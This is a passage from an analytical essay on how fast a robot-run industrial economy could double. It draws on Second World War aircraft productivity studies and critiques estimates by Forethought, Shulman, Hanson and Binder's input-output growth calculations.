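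Between January 1942 and the aircraft industry's wartime peak, hours worked and factory floor space both grew to about 2.5 times their starting level, while the number of planes produced grew to about 3.5 times. These figures come from *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023), a study of monthly reports from 61 aircraft plants. The study measures total factor productivity, which is output relative to labor and capital combined, as Y/(K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)), where Y is the number of planes, K is floor space and L is hours worked. Because K and L both grew to about 2.5 times their starting level, the denominator did too, and productivity rose by a factor of 3.5/2.5, or about 40 percent. The gain was larger when output is measured by weight, because planes were getting bigger.

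Economists have long cited wartime factories as evidence of learning by doing, the idea that producers improve as they gain experience. Plants that had built more planes needed fewer hours for each one. But the government also gave more orders to plants that were already efficient, which could explain part of the apparent learning. Ilzetzki found that plants that had produced more in total had already been more productive in the preceding year.

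To separate cause from effect, he used changes in military strategy. When the military needed more bombers, for example, orders tended to rise at every bomber plant, whether or not that plant had become more efficient. He therefore predicted demand for each model at each plant from the output of the same broad type of aircraft at all other plants. He then compared how productivity changed on production lines with larger and smaller predicted increases in demand.

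A 1 percent increase in demand raised productivity by about a third of a percent within a year. At plants that had used their buildings most intensively at the start of the war, gains in output per hour were about 60 percent larger than at other plants, and gains in total factor productivity were about twice as large. Ilzetzki calls this learning by necessity. The busiest plants could not easily meet new orders by working longer, so they had the most to gain from better methods.

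These plants sent more work to outside suppliers. Six months after a rise in demand, they had moved about 10 percent of their production hours to feeder plants. They also limited absences better than other plants. Ilzetzki reached the same main conclusions in the version of the study published in the American Economic Review in 2024.

His method is better than simply comparing experience and cost, but it measures differences between aircraft plants rather than the war's effect on all industry. Productivity rose by less than demand, so the plants still needed more labor and capital to fill their orders.

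Shipyards also became famous for improving with practice, especially those that built Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo ship. Ilzetzki notes that the economist Peter Thompson later found that growth in capital per worker explained a large part of the rise in shipyard productivity. Practice therefore explained only part of the gain, and a new yard could not expect the same improvement without similar investment. When Ilzetzki allowed for spending on equipment in his own study, his result hardly changed.

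The economic historian Alexander Field has argued that productivity in manufacturing as a whole fell during the war. This could happen even with large gains in aircraft and ships. Suppose output per worker rises by 40 percent in an industry with a fifth of all factory workers and falls by 15 percent in the rest of manufacturing. If both groups started at the same level, the average falls by 4 percent.

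Measured productivity growth also depends on when the measurement starts. A car factory that switches to aircraft engines loses production while it installs new tools and retrains its workers. Its output per worker may then improve quickly. A study that starts with the first engine instead of the last car includes the improvement but misses the loss.

Many other things lowered productivity in wartime factories. Production lines stopped when materials failed to arrive, and some employers kept workers they could not yet use. In September 1943 factories were losing more than 8 percent of their workers a month, a rate of almost 100 percent a year, so they were constantly training replacements. Aircraft plants and shipyards could make up for the lost productivity because they built large numbers of the same product. Plants that had short production runs or often changed products had less chance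 to do so.

If all industry expanded quickly, factories would repeatedly have to change products and install unfamiliar machines, and the resulting losses could offset much of what they gained from long production runs. Robots that could copy skills from one another would reduce the cost of retraining, but they would still have to wait for tools and materials.

### What extra workers could have changed

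In 1941, with millions still unemployed, the most useful extra workers would have been skilled machinists for the toolmakers. Machinists who never tired could have kept those shops running through the night. Extra builders could also have helped finish new plants sooner. Ilzetzki found that the floor space in use at aircraft plants most closely matched their spending on buildings nine months earlier, and some of that delay was construction work.

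Existing factories also had unused capacity. Ilzetzki compared the hours people worked at each aircraft plant with the hours they would have worked if the plant had kept as many workers on day and night as it had on Monday morning. The median plant reached 52 percent of that maximum at the end of 1942, compared with about 35 percent in normal times. Robots working the unfilled hours could in principle have almost doubled the hours worked in the same buildings.

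However, metals and parts were so scarce in 1942 that aircraft plants could not have used most of those extra hours. Output would have risen much more if mines and parts makers had received robots too. Even then, the country would have needed new smelters, power stations and rubber plants.

By 1944 extra workers could have ended the shortages in foundries, forges, lumber camps and textile mills. West Coast aircraft plants would also have had less trouble filling jobs. But total munitions output would probably not have risen much, because the military was cutting orders and some steel and aluminum plants were idle for lack of demand.

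If the United States had tried to double its industry again in 1944, it would soon have run short of workers, because hardly anyone was unemployed even though some furnaces and smelters were idle. *Allocating Labor Supply* credits the original labor reserve with allowing the country to produce so much without effective control over where people worked. A country that began a similar expansion at full employment would lack that reserve, so its first few million robots would be doing work that unemployed people and new entrants did between 1940 and 1943.

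## The estimate that robot-run industry could double in about a year

Unlike a reserve of unemployed workers, a robot workforce could keep growing by building more robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimates that robot-run industry could double in about a year with today's physical technology. By comparison, the last doubling of the world's robots took six years. The estimate assumes that AI can already do the mental part of every job, so that only physical work and equipment limit industry's growth.

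### Three stages, and a tenfold gain from AI direction

Davidson and Hadshar divide the expansion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. The workers wear phones or other sensors, and AI uses the pictures and sound these capture to advise each person, improve how the factory runs and coordinate large projects.

In the second stage, robots gradually take over the physical work until they do all of it. A whole set of factories would reproduce together, making the parts for the machines that make the parts, because a single robot probably could not copy itself. In the third stage, nanotechnology, atomic-scale machines build larger things. Small things take less time to build, partly because they have more surface for their weight and can take in material faster.

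The first stage could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years, according to Forethought. The figure comes from multiplying three rough factors:

- **Better workers, about 2:** in studies of mostly manual jobs, the very best workers at a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average.
- **Better-run firms, about 3:** a firm two standard deviations above the average (roughly the top 2 percent) is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive.
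- **More manual workers, about 2:** people whose office jobs AI has taken over move to physical work.

The product is 12, which the paper rounds down to 10. But the factors overlap, since a firm may be productive because it has good workers. And doubling the manual workforce is plausible only in rich countries, because manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide.

A bigger problem is that more and better workers still need machines and materials. The wartime aircraft plants needed far more floor space even as their methods improved. Getting ten times the output from mostly existing equipment within a few years seems very unlikely, even if AI could manage a factory far better than anyone did in 1943.

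### Dividing factory capital by yearly output

One way to estimate the doubling time is to calculate how long factories would take to produce equipment equal to their own value. A $1 billion factory that adds $1 billion of value a year could in principle pay for a second factory in one year.

Citing the Bureau of Economic Analysis, Forethought reports that US manufacturing had $5.4 billion of physical capital and $2.6 billion of value added in 2022. Those figures must be in trillions. In the Bureau's data, private nonresidential capital was already worth $127 billion in 1925 (FRED, *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets*), and the accommodation industry alone had $579 billion of fixed assets in 2022 (CEIC, *United States NIPA 2023*). The wrong unit doesn't affect the ratio of capital to annual value added, which is 5.4/2.6, or 2.1 years.

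Davidson and Hadshar then adjust this figure of 2.1 years. The calculation leaves out construction time, which they treat as a small problem because determined builders have finished ambitious factories in under a year. It also leaves out the cost of labor, which is very roughly half the cost of producing capital, but they expect factories that run day and night to more than make up for that. They also suppose that AI management would shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, which would bring it down to between about six months and a year. Their final estimate is roughly a year or less.

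The one-year result depends almost entirely on a guess about the gain from AI management. That guess starts at 6, the product of a factor of 2 for better workers and a factor of 3 for better firms, and is then lowered because new factories are hard to build quickly. Much of the evidence behind those factors concerns differences between workers, whereas the doubling time depends on output per dollar of equipment. A worker who fits car doors twice as fast won't raise the plant's output if the paint shop is already full. Running machines for more hours would help, but steel mills, refineries and chip plants already run around the clock.

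The ratio of 2.1 years is also a payback time rather than a doubling time. Suppose each dollar of capital produces A dollars of new capital a year, and the new capital starts work immediately. Total capital then grows at a continuous rate of A. With A = 2.6/5.4 = 0.48, the doubling time is 0.69/0.48, or 1.4 years. This is shorter than the payback time because equipment built in the first few months helps to build the rest. The estimate could therefore have started from a lower figure.

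Most of what the estimate leaves out would lengthen the doubling time. If only a share s of output goes into new capital, and a fraction d of existing capital wears out each year, the growth rate falls to sA − d, where A is annual output per unit of capital. If new capital also takes L years to start producing, growth falls further, to the rate g that solves g = sAe^(−gL) − d.

The $5.4 trillion also leaves out the mines, power plants and railways that supply the factories. Value added excludes what a factory buys, so the calculation has to count its suppliers' equipment separately. Binder does this in *The AI industrial explosion part 1* using data on what each industry buys. The $5.4 trillion also excludes the robots that would replace factory workers.

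Much of manufacturing value added also comes from food, medicines, fuel and other goods that are not capital goods. A bakery can't make lathes, so the economy would need a different mix of factories before it could reinvest all its output. The new mix could raise or lower the ratio. For example, machinery makers may need less equipment per dollar of value added than refineries do.

The table shows how much some of these factors matter. Each row after the first changes one assumption. The wear rate and the figures for suppliers are only illustrations.

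| Assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| All output reinvested, with no wear and no wait | 1.4 years |
| 8 percent of capital wears out each year | 1.7 years |
| Each of about 13 million factory workers needs a $100,000 robot as a replacement | 1.8 years |
| Suppliers add 30 percent of the value and need $4 of capital per dollar of yearly value added | 1.8 years |
| New capital takes a year to start producing | 2.0 years |
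| People consume half of the output | 2.9 years |
| AI management doubles output per dollar of capital | 0.7 years |

When wear, robots, suppliers and a one-year wait are all included, the doubling time is about 3.6 years. Doubling output per dollar of capital through better management would cut that to about 1.8 years, but if people then consumed half of the output, it would return to 3.6 years. These figures all assume an economy that already has enough robots and the right factories, so they leave out the time needed to get there. Even so, a doubling time of 3.6 years would be faster than the 4.4 years American industry took during the war.

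### How long a robot takes to pay for itself

Davidson and Hadshar's other estimate starts with a humanoid robot that can do any manual job. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. The robot works day and night, which triples the value of its work, and AI directs it to work as well as the most productive people, which doubles that value to $240,000 a year. If the robot costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. Forethought estimates that current humanoids cost $30,000 to $150,000, so the payback time could be anywhere from six weeks to seven and a half months.

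The authors think five months is too short, mainly because of the cost of the factories that make the robots. A robot's price today includes only a small part of that cost, since the owner can spread it over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots doubles in a year, the factories have to double too, and one year's production has to cover their whole cost. That makes the factory part of the price ten times as large, or five times as large if doubling takes two years.

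To work out this correction, let f be the share of the robot's price that pays for plant, and T the payback time in years. The robot has to earn its full cost in that time, so, in thousands of dollars, 240T = 100 × (1 − f + 10f/T). If plant accounts for a fifth of the price, T is 1.1 years. If it accounts for the whole price, T is 2.0 years. So the authors' corrected range of one to two years follows from their assumptions, at least before adding the cost of building in a hurry. They expect that cost to be small if the doubling takes two years.

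They then allow for half that time, supposing that half the cost of a robot today pays for human mental work that AI would do almost for free. This brings their estimate back to about a year or less. They give this method less weight than the one based on factory capital. At the end of the appendix that contains both calculations, they estimate that the first doublings would take "a few years", although their estimate in the main text is around one year.

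Wages are a poor guide to what a very large number of robots could produce. The first robots would be worth $240,000 a year because workers are scarce and there are machines for the robots to use. As robots became common, the price of their work would fall. We also can't tell from a robot's earnings whether there will be enough steel, motors and electricity to build the next one.

### Shulman's and Hanson's earlier versions

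Carl Shulman, a researcher who has advised the funder Open Philanthropy, made a similar argument in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. He imagined a $50,000 robot that does work worth a few hundred thousand dollars a year and pays for itself within months. But he said this financial return would differ from the physical return, which matters for growth. He also thought doubling industry in a year could raise capital costs tenfold. He expected mass production, better designs and free mental work to offset the increase, and concluded that the doubling time would be less than a year and then fall to months.

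Shulman told Patel that Davidson's earlier report on the speed of AI progress had grown out of Shulman's own work. The similarity between Shulman's and Davidson's robot estimates is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

The economist Robin Hanson used economic history to estimate much shorter doubling times. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Growth became 60 to 250 times faster at each change, so he suggested that after another such change the economy would double in a week to a month. But dividing 15 years by 60 to 250 gives a range of about three weeks to three months. Two past changes are also very little evidence for the size of a third.

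Hanson later argued in Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* that labor limits growth because factories can usually double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, while the number of workers grows slowly. If machines could replace nearly all workers, he argued, the economy could double every month or so. To do that, each dollar of capital would have to produce about $8.30 of new capital a year, 17 times the figure for American manufacturing in 2022. Hanson could still be right about why labor limits growth, even though his doubling time looks far too short for present-day factories.

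### Why later doublings might be faster

Davidson and Hadshar think the doubling time would get shorter, because products usually get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. An experience curve measures how far cost falls each time total production to date doubles. If robots and their equipment cost half as much to make, the same workforce can make twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. If robot technology stayed the same, Davidson and Hadshar would expect a constant doubling time.

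No reliable experience curve exists for robots. The investment firm ARK Invest says one doubling of production is enough to halve their cost, but it doesn't publish its raw data. Estimates of the number of doublings needed to halve costs in other industries are 1 to 2.5 for hardware, 2 to 10 for energy and 1 to 10 for chemicals. The estimate is 3 for the whole economy and only 0.2 for computer chips, which the authors regard as an outlier. They conclude that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

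Suppose the doubling time halves with every three doublings of the number of robots, and the first doubling takes a year. Each doubling then takes 79 percent as long as the one before. After eleven doublings, or about four and a half years, there would be roughly 2,000 times as many robots, and the next doubling would take about a month. If the pattern continued, the number of robots would become infinite in just under five years. That can't happen, so the pattern must break at some point, but we can't tell from the curve when it will.

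The authors calculate that the Earth could power about a billion times as many humanoids as people have built so far, and they apply experience curves to the whole increase. The doubling time ends up at a few days in their conservative case, a few hours in the middle one and less than a second in the aggressive one. The last result suggests that these curves are useless over such a large range.

Even over the first few doublings, robots would probably get cheaper much faster than the things they need. People have made fewer than 100,000 humanoids, so the total ever made could double many times in a few years. They have made so much steel and cement that doubling those totals would take years, even with a very large increase in yearly output. A robot economy needs all of these, and the authors acknowledge that any type of capital with a worse experience curve could hold back the rest.

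It is also unclear how much of the improvement experience causes, as with the wartime aircraft plants and shipyards. In many industries total production has grown steadily, which makes it hard to separate the effect of experience from that of research and time. If production doubled every month, engineers would have only a month to learn from each doubling. AI could analyze the results faster, but it would still have to wait for durability tests to finish.

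### What fruit flies and rats show

Davidson and Hadshar use organisms to judge how short doubling times could eventually become. Some bacteria double in hours, but they may be too simple to build an economy. Fruit flies have brains, and in ideal conditions their numbers can double in days. Rats need about six weeks. The authors take this as evidence that robots could eventually double in number in days or weeks.

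Flies and rats show that physics allows a complex moving body, with senses and a brain, to reproduce this fast. It doesn't follow that engineers could design a machine that does the same, or that such a machine could make turbines and computer chips, since a fly only has to make more flies.

Flies and rats also eat food that other organisms have made, so counting only the animals is like counting a factory without the mines and power plants that supply it. Cyanobacteria are a fairer comparison because they make their own food from sunlight. Shulman told Patel that the fastest can double in a day, but that the ideal conditions they need are hard to maintain.

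Larger and more complex organisms generally reproduce more slowly. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, the interviewer Rob Wiblin suggested that an economy making many complicated goods might therefore take years to double. He thought human populations grow by only about 4 percent a year even in very good conditions, doubling in about 18 years.

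Shulman agreed that the trend is real but thought food and learning explain much of it. A person needs years to learn what an adult knows, while a new robot could get a copy of a trained AI at once. This is a convincing reason not to use human population growth as a guide. His example for food was the modern meat chicken, which in six weeks grows far larger than a wild adult because it can eat as much as it likes. But the chicken doesn't reproduce in that time, and farmers need land and a growing season to produce its feed.

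## Calculating maximum growth from input-output tables

An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry to make its product. Economists can use it to include the suppliers' equipment, which the ratio of factory capital to output leaves out. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, used the American tables to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. He estimates that it would double in 1.2 years if plants ran day and night and all output were reinvested.

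### Leontief's tables and von Neumann's growth rate

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables in the 1930s. Statisticians ask businesses what they buy and from whom, then add up the answers by industry. The tables might show how much electricity and ore it takes to make a dollar's worth of aluminum, and how much aluminum goes into a dollar's worth of planes. A planner can work backward through these entries to calculate how much electricity an order for planes will require. According to Binder, Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project American steel needs for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could return to war production.

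The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow with given production methods if it reinvests all its output. At this rate, called the Von Neumann growth rate, every industry grows equally fast, since otherwise some industry would eventually run short of another's product. The rate therefore applies only to an economy that already has the right mix of industries.

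If nobody consumes or trades anything, each year's output has three uses. Some of it is used up in making other goods, some replaces worn-out capital, and the rest becomes new capital. In symbols:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is a list of every industry's yearly output and g is the growth rate. A, D and B are tables of what each industry needs per unit of yearly output. A lists the inputs it uses up, D the replacements for worn-out capital, and B the capital it must have in place. The last term contains g because an economy growing at 10 percent a year has to add a tenth to its capital each year.

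Suppose an economy makes only machines and electricity, and nothing wears out. Making 1 unit of machines per year requires 0.5 units of installed machines and 0.2 units of electricity. Making 1 unit of electricity per year requires 2 units of installed machines. Making 1 unit of machines per year therefore requires 0.5 units of machines in machine shops and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 units in power plants, for a total of 0.9. Since a stock of 0.9 units produces 1 new unit a year, the economy can grow at a rate of 1/0.9, or 1.11 a year, and double in about seven and a half months.

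If generating electricity took twice as many machines, the power plants would have to hold 0.8 units. Growth would fall to 1/1.3, or 0.77 a year, even though the machine shops had not changed. If instead the original economy also needed 0.1 units of robots per unit of machine output, and its machine shops could build them, it would need a total stock of 1.0 units. Growth would then be 1.0 a year, and the doubling time would be less than a month longer than in the original economy.

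Wear has a similar effect. If a tenth of the original economy's machines wore out each year, its growth rate would fall from 1.11 to 1.01 a year. Growth also depends on the mix of machines. On the fastest path, five-ninths of them are in machine shops and four-ninths are in power plants. An economy that started with most of its machines in power plants would grow more slowly until it had built more machine shops.

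The same equation works for hundreds of industries. The growth rate is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix (I − A − D)⁻¹B, where I is the identity matrix. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a list of numbers whose proportions it leaves unchanged. This matrix adds up all the capital that each product requires, including the capital its suppliers and their suppliers need. In the original two-sector economy, the largest eigenvalue is 0.9.

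### Binder's data and first result

The latest detailed American tables are for 2017. They cover 402 industries, and Binder used the 398 that match a product in the tables. He took figures for each industry's capital and the wear on it from the Bureau of Economic Analysis. He added public roads, water systems and power utilities because private industry depends on them. This raised the total capital from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

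With free labor and plants running as they do now, *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a growth rate of 0.61 a year, or a doubling time of 1.1 years. To grow this fast, the economy would need a very different mix of output from today's. When Binder includes the cost of robots, machinery makes up 17.1 percent of output, compared with 1.1 percent today, and construction makes up 19.5 percent, compared with 4.7 percent. Binder separately estimates that shifting to such a mix would take several years.

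He repeated the free-labor calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser tables with 45 sectors. The results range from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data he considers unreliable. The United States figure is also 0.54 in these tables, so the American result is typical of these countries. But statisticians in rich countries measure capital in similar ways, so a mistake in those methods could affect all the results.

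### Running the same equipment for more hours

Many factories stand idle at night and on weekends. If a plant doubles its hours, it makes twice as much with the same equipment, so it needs half as much capital per unit of output but the same amount of steel. In the two-sector economy, running every machine twice as long would cut the necessary stock from 0.9 units to 0.45 and double the growth rate.

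Binder compares four levels of utilization, meaning how fully plants use their equipment. The first is current operation. The second is "full production", in which plants work at capacity during their existing shifts. This raises growth with free labor to 0.77 a year. The third is "emergency" operation, in which plants run day and night as in wartime but still stop for maintenance and tool changes. The fourth is 168 hours a week, with no stops. He expects robot factories to fall between the last two.

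The table shows how the growth rate changes as the calculation adds other costs one at a time. The calculation doubles the cost of mining and fossil fuels to allow for worse deposits and cleaner energy. The waits average one month for equipment and six months for structures.

| Assumptions, each row adding to the one above | Current | Emergency | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor, all output reinvested | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
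| Robots and computers have a cost | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and fossil fuels cost twice as much | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| New capital takes time to start work | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People also consume | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

The last row corresponds to doubling times of 3.0, 2.2 and 1.2 years. Growth is 0.79 a year when robots cost money and plants run day and night, but 0.61 a year when labor is free and plants keep today's hours, so longer running hours more than make up for the cost of robots.

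The emergency figures for factories come from a Census Bureau survey of how much plants could make if nothing limited their hours. Most managers have never run their plants that way, so their answers are partly guesses. The median aircraft plant got only about halfway to round-the-clock staffing in 1942, but Binder's fast-growing economy would have enough mines and parts makers to avoid that year's shortages.

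The 168-hour figures are less believable. Power utilities already run for the equivalent of 140 hours a week, so they can raise output by only a fifth. Construction firms work about 40 hours, so in the calculation their equipment produces more than four times as much. Binder also assumes that a machine lasts the same number of years however hard it runs. He calculates that if wear rose in proportion to output, growth would be about 2.5 percentage points lower at emergency utilization and 9 points lower at 168 hours a week.

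### Why expensive robots still allow fast growth

Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot body working around the clock replaces about four workers, each costing $70,000 a year. The economy then needs roughly 10 cents' worth of robots for every dollar of yearly physical labor they replace.

He adds computers in data centers to control the robots and do office work. He uses Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that matching a human brain takes about a thousand trillion calculations a second. At that rate, a server costing $425,000, including its share of the building and power supply, replaces about 130 workers. This adds 5 cents of capital per dollar of yearly labor. In the fast-growing economy, making robots accounts for 1.4 percent of output and data centers for 0.5 percent.

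When robots and computers both cost ten times as much, growth at current utilization falls from 0.56 to 0.33 a year, and the doubling time rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years. The doubling time less than doubles because replacing labor takes only a small share of the total capital. As a rough estimate that ignores wear, the capital needed for each unit of yearly output is 1 divided by the growth rate. That is 1.64 units with free labor and 1.79 with robots and computers at their expected prices, a difference of 0.15. Multiplying this difference by ten brings the total to about 3.1 units, which gives a growth rate of 0.32.

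In his later article, Binder wrote that a tenfold increase in these costs would not significantly affect growth. That seems too strong, because the doubling time would be almost twice as long. A tenfold increase is also plausible, since a $100,000 robot that worked at a third of a person's speed would cost ten times as much for the same work as the robot he assumes.

The cost of the computers is even less certain. Carlsmith's plausible range spans a factor of 10,000, so the tenfold case covers only a small part of it. Binder accepts that costs 1,000 times higher could slow growth a lot, but he expects them to fall quickly, as the cost of running AI has so far.

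### How much people consume

All these growth rates except those in the table's last row are for an economy in which people consume nothing. To allow for consumption, Binder uses a formula from the economics of saving. If G is the highest possible growth rate, the best rate for people who want to consume is (G − ρ)/η. Here ρ is how much they prefer consumption now to consumption later, and η is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them as they get richer.

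Setting ρ to about 0.1 a year and η to about 1.5 reproduces Binder's results. With G at 0.59, these values give growth of about 0.33 a year, close to his 0.32. He cites estimates of η from about 1 to 2. Raising η from 1 to 2, with ρ still at 0.1, lengthens the doubling time from 1.4 to 2.8 years.

The formula describes what a single planner should choose, not what owners and governments would do. A simpler calculation multiplies the maximum growth rate by the share of output that the economy reinvests, counting only the output left after replacing worn-out capital. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, and that consumption would double just as often. But if people kept consuming four-fifths of output, a maximum rate of 0.59 would fall to about 0.12, and the economy would take almost six years to double, growing more slowly than American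 industry did during the Second World War.

Binder expects people to reinvest much more than they do now, because firms and countries compete. Suppose two countries of equal size could each grow at 0.80 a year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half. After two years the first produces more than twice as much as the second. A country that feared its neighbor might therefore feel it had to keep up.

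A reader of the first part of Binder's series asked who would buy all the goods if the economy doubled every month. Another reader replied that factories can keep building factories whether or not ordinary people want their products. Arms races and religious or political projects could also absorb unlimited output. The first reader thought these were special cases, not the normal continuation of today's economy.

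The objection affects whether anyone would choose to grow at the maximum rate, but not the rate itself. The owners of new factories would have to prefer building more factories to spending the proceeds. Military rivalry would give them a reason to, as would the prospect of much higher consumption a few years later. Without either, growth could be well below the maximum even with plenty of robots.

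### Changing the production methods

Binder's first calculation keeps the production methods of 2017 and replaces only the workers. In Part 3 of the series he changes the methods too, using only techniques that exist or once existed. His central estimate for the maximum growth rate is between 1 and 2 per year, a doubling time of four to eight months.

He starts from 0.68 a year at emergency utilization. This figure includes the cost of robots and much shorter building times than today's, but not the higher costs of mining and energy. He then considers four changes:

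- **No people on site:** factories no longer need offices, payroll departments or driver's cabs. This alone raises growth to 0.88 a year.
- **Better management:** plants move closer to the best in their industry. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile makes about 50 percent more from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder assumes AI could close about a third of that gap, and the effect on growth is modest.
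- **Less durable equipment:** if an economy doubles every year, it is a billion times larger after 30 years, so there is little point in building a machine to last that long. A cheaper machine that wears out sooner would allow faster growth.
- **More labor and less equipment:** robots and computers would do a worker's job for about 8 percent of today's wage, so firms would use more labor and fewer labor-saving machines.

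Together the four changes give 1.28 a year, or 1.41 with more optimistic assumptions about cheaper equipment. The first change is convincing, since a building without office workers doesn't need offices. The last two are much less certain. The optimistic limits on how cheaply each type of equipment could be built are engineering estimates by Claude, an AI model, and are not based on measurements. The figures for replacing equipment with labor come from studies of small wage changes, and Binder applies them to a wage drop of more than 90 percent.

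His second approach uses older American tables, going back to 1947. Assuming free labor, the maximum growth rate calculated from these tables has more than halved since then. Over those decades, industry replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also increased the equipment needed for each ton of steel. If robots made labor cheap, an older method that used more labor and less equipment could become the better choice.

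A computer program chose the best available method for each product from the input-output tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Binder could compare only 97 of the 398 sectors across years, because many products had changed too much or the older tables grouped them differently. If the program chose a 1972 aluminum smelter, it also had to use the construction methods and legal services of 1972.

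When he used only the products he could compare most reliably, in tons or kilowatt-hours, and also removed what human workers need, he calculated growth of 1.12 a year. Including all 97 sectors and the changes in management and durability raised it to between 1.69 and 1.84.

The 1.12 figure is better evidence than the higher ones because a kilowatt-hour was the same in 1947 as in 2017. Machinery is harder to compare, since a machine tool from 1987 may not be precise enough to make the parts of a modern robot. Older plants may also have needed less equipment partly because they had fewer pollution controls, and a country might not want to give up those controls.

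The older tables also give some idea of how far the maximum rate can exceed actual growth. The maximum rate for 1947 was twice that for 2017, which means the American economy of 1947 could have doubled in under seven months if labor had been free, the mix of industries had been the best possible, and everything had been reinvested. During World War II, when production methods were similar, industrial output took more than four years to double.

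Civilian needs, munitions production and eventually a lack of workers all held growth back, so the comparison doesn't refute Binder. It does fit Grilo's view in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is.

### What the tables leave out

Binder's first estimate assumes fixed production methods, which makes it too low in some ways, since firms would find better methods once labor was cheap. But it could also be too high, because Binder measures capital by its net value, which counts an old machine as worth less than a new one. If the old machine still makes nearly as much, a new plant with the same capacity costs more than that net value. For example, if equipment is worth 60 percent of its price when new but still works at full capacity, the growth rate of 0.61 falls to roughly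 0.4. No correction is needed if equipment loses output as fast as it loses value. Real equipment probably falls between these two cases.

Binder also treats the United States as a closed economy that exports nothing and makes everything it now imports. This is accurate for the world as a whole, which has no one to trade with. But a single country would have to build industries it may not have, using methods that the American tables may describe badly. It could avoid some of this work by continuing to trade, although its suppliers would then have to expand as well.

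The calculation also assumes that robots can do every task in the industries that make capital goods. Jobs such as nursing don't matter, because the fast-growing economy doesn't need them. Binder argues that if people still had to do one industrial task in twenty, output could grow 20-fold before workers ran short, because the people freed from the other nineteen could do the remaining one. This works only if those people can learn it. Jones and Tonetti, two economists who modeled automation, found that output remains limited by its "weakest links", and that productivity growth slows dramatically when no more tasks are being automated.

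Even a table with 398 sectors can be too coarse to show a shortage of one machine. Binder's capital figures cover only about 70 broad industries, and each sector gets the figure for its industry. The calculation therefore assigns makers of advanced chips the same amount of capital per dollar of output as electronics makers in general. The tables also treat every dollar of machinery as equally easy for the industry to supply. But only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. According to *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, each machine costs about $300 million and weighs 180 tons.

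The reader of Part 1 who raised the problem of chips still expected a fairly fast expansion, but thought it could be difficult to double production of cutting-edge chips every year with current technology. Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that his calculation described an economy already arranged for fast growth, not today's. He argued that chips are too small a part of all capital in that economy to hold back the rest, even if they cost much more than he expects, and that building more chip plants could offset a longer wait for each one.

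Suppose a chip plant takes three years to build and the economy grows at 0.59 a year. By the time the plant opens, the economy is about six times as large as when construction began, so chipmakers have to start enough plants to supply that larger economy. That is expensive, but an economy could afford it if chip plants were only a small share of its investment.

The reader, unconvinced, replied that everything depends on whether much higher spending can speed up a very complex industry with long lead times. He suggested that chips might become the bottleneck after, say, the fourth doubling instead of the first. Binder acknowledged that he had not studied the question in detail and that the shortage might be hidden inside a larger sector. In Part 3 he gave chip plants their own delays for testing and production, but he left out order backlogs, which he regards as queues rather than time needed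 to build anything.

The cost of doubling chip production every year looks manageable when considered alone. Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors Moores Law and Rocks Law* (2025) puts the cost of an advanced chip plant at more than $10 billion and the yearly capital spending of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, at 30 to 50 percent of its revenue. If TSMC spends 40 percent, its capacity grows by 20 percent a year and 15 percent of its equipment wears out each year, it has about $1.14 of capital for each dollar of revenue. To double every year, it would have to invest about 96 percent of its revenue. TSMC couldn't pay for that by itself, but an economy that reinvested most of its output could.

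It is less clear that money could buy enough lithography machines. ASML and its suppliers would also have to double their output every year, and new factories would have to make parts that very few people know how to make. The tables include the cost of a machine but not the time it takes to learn to build one, so Binder's argument shows that chips are affordable but not that the industry could expand fast enough.

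A shortage of the most advanced chips might still have only a limited effect on growth. Another reader pointed out that older chips don't need these machines and would be easier to make in large numbers. If running AI on older chips took ten times as much computing equipment, growth would stay above the 0.33 a year in Binder's pessimistic case, because that case also assumes the robots are ten times as expensive.

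## Changing what industry makes and building the first robots

No economy today makes the mix of goods that would let it grow at the maximum rate. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery's share of output is about 16 times its share in the American economy now, so machinery output has to double four more times than output as a whole. Until it does, the country lacks the machines to build mines, factories and power plants quickly. Binder adds that the machine tools for making robots are in short supply. The first doubling would therefore be slower than later ones.

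The simplified economy that makes only machines and electricity shows how this works. It grows fastest, doubling every seven and a half months, when it has five machines in machine shops for every four in power plants. Suppose it starts instead with one unit of machines in its machine shops and eight in its power plants. It has more electricity than its machine shops can use, so it sends every new machine to the machine shops. After about 14 months, the machine shops have grown tenfold and can use all the electricity. The economy starts adding power plants only then, so its electricity output takes 21 months from the start to double.

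### A formula for the first doubling

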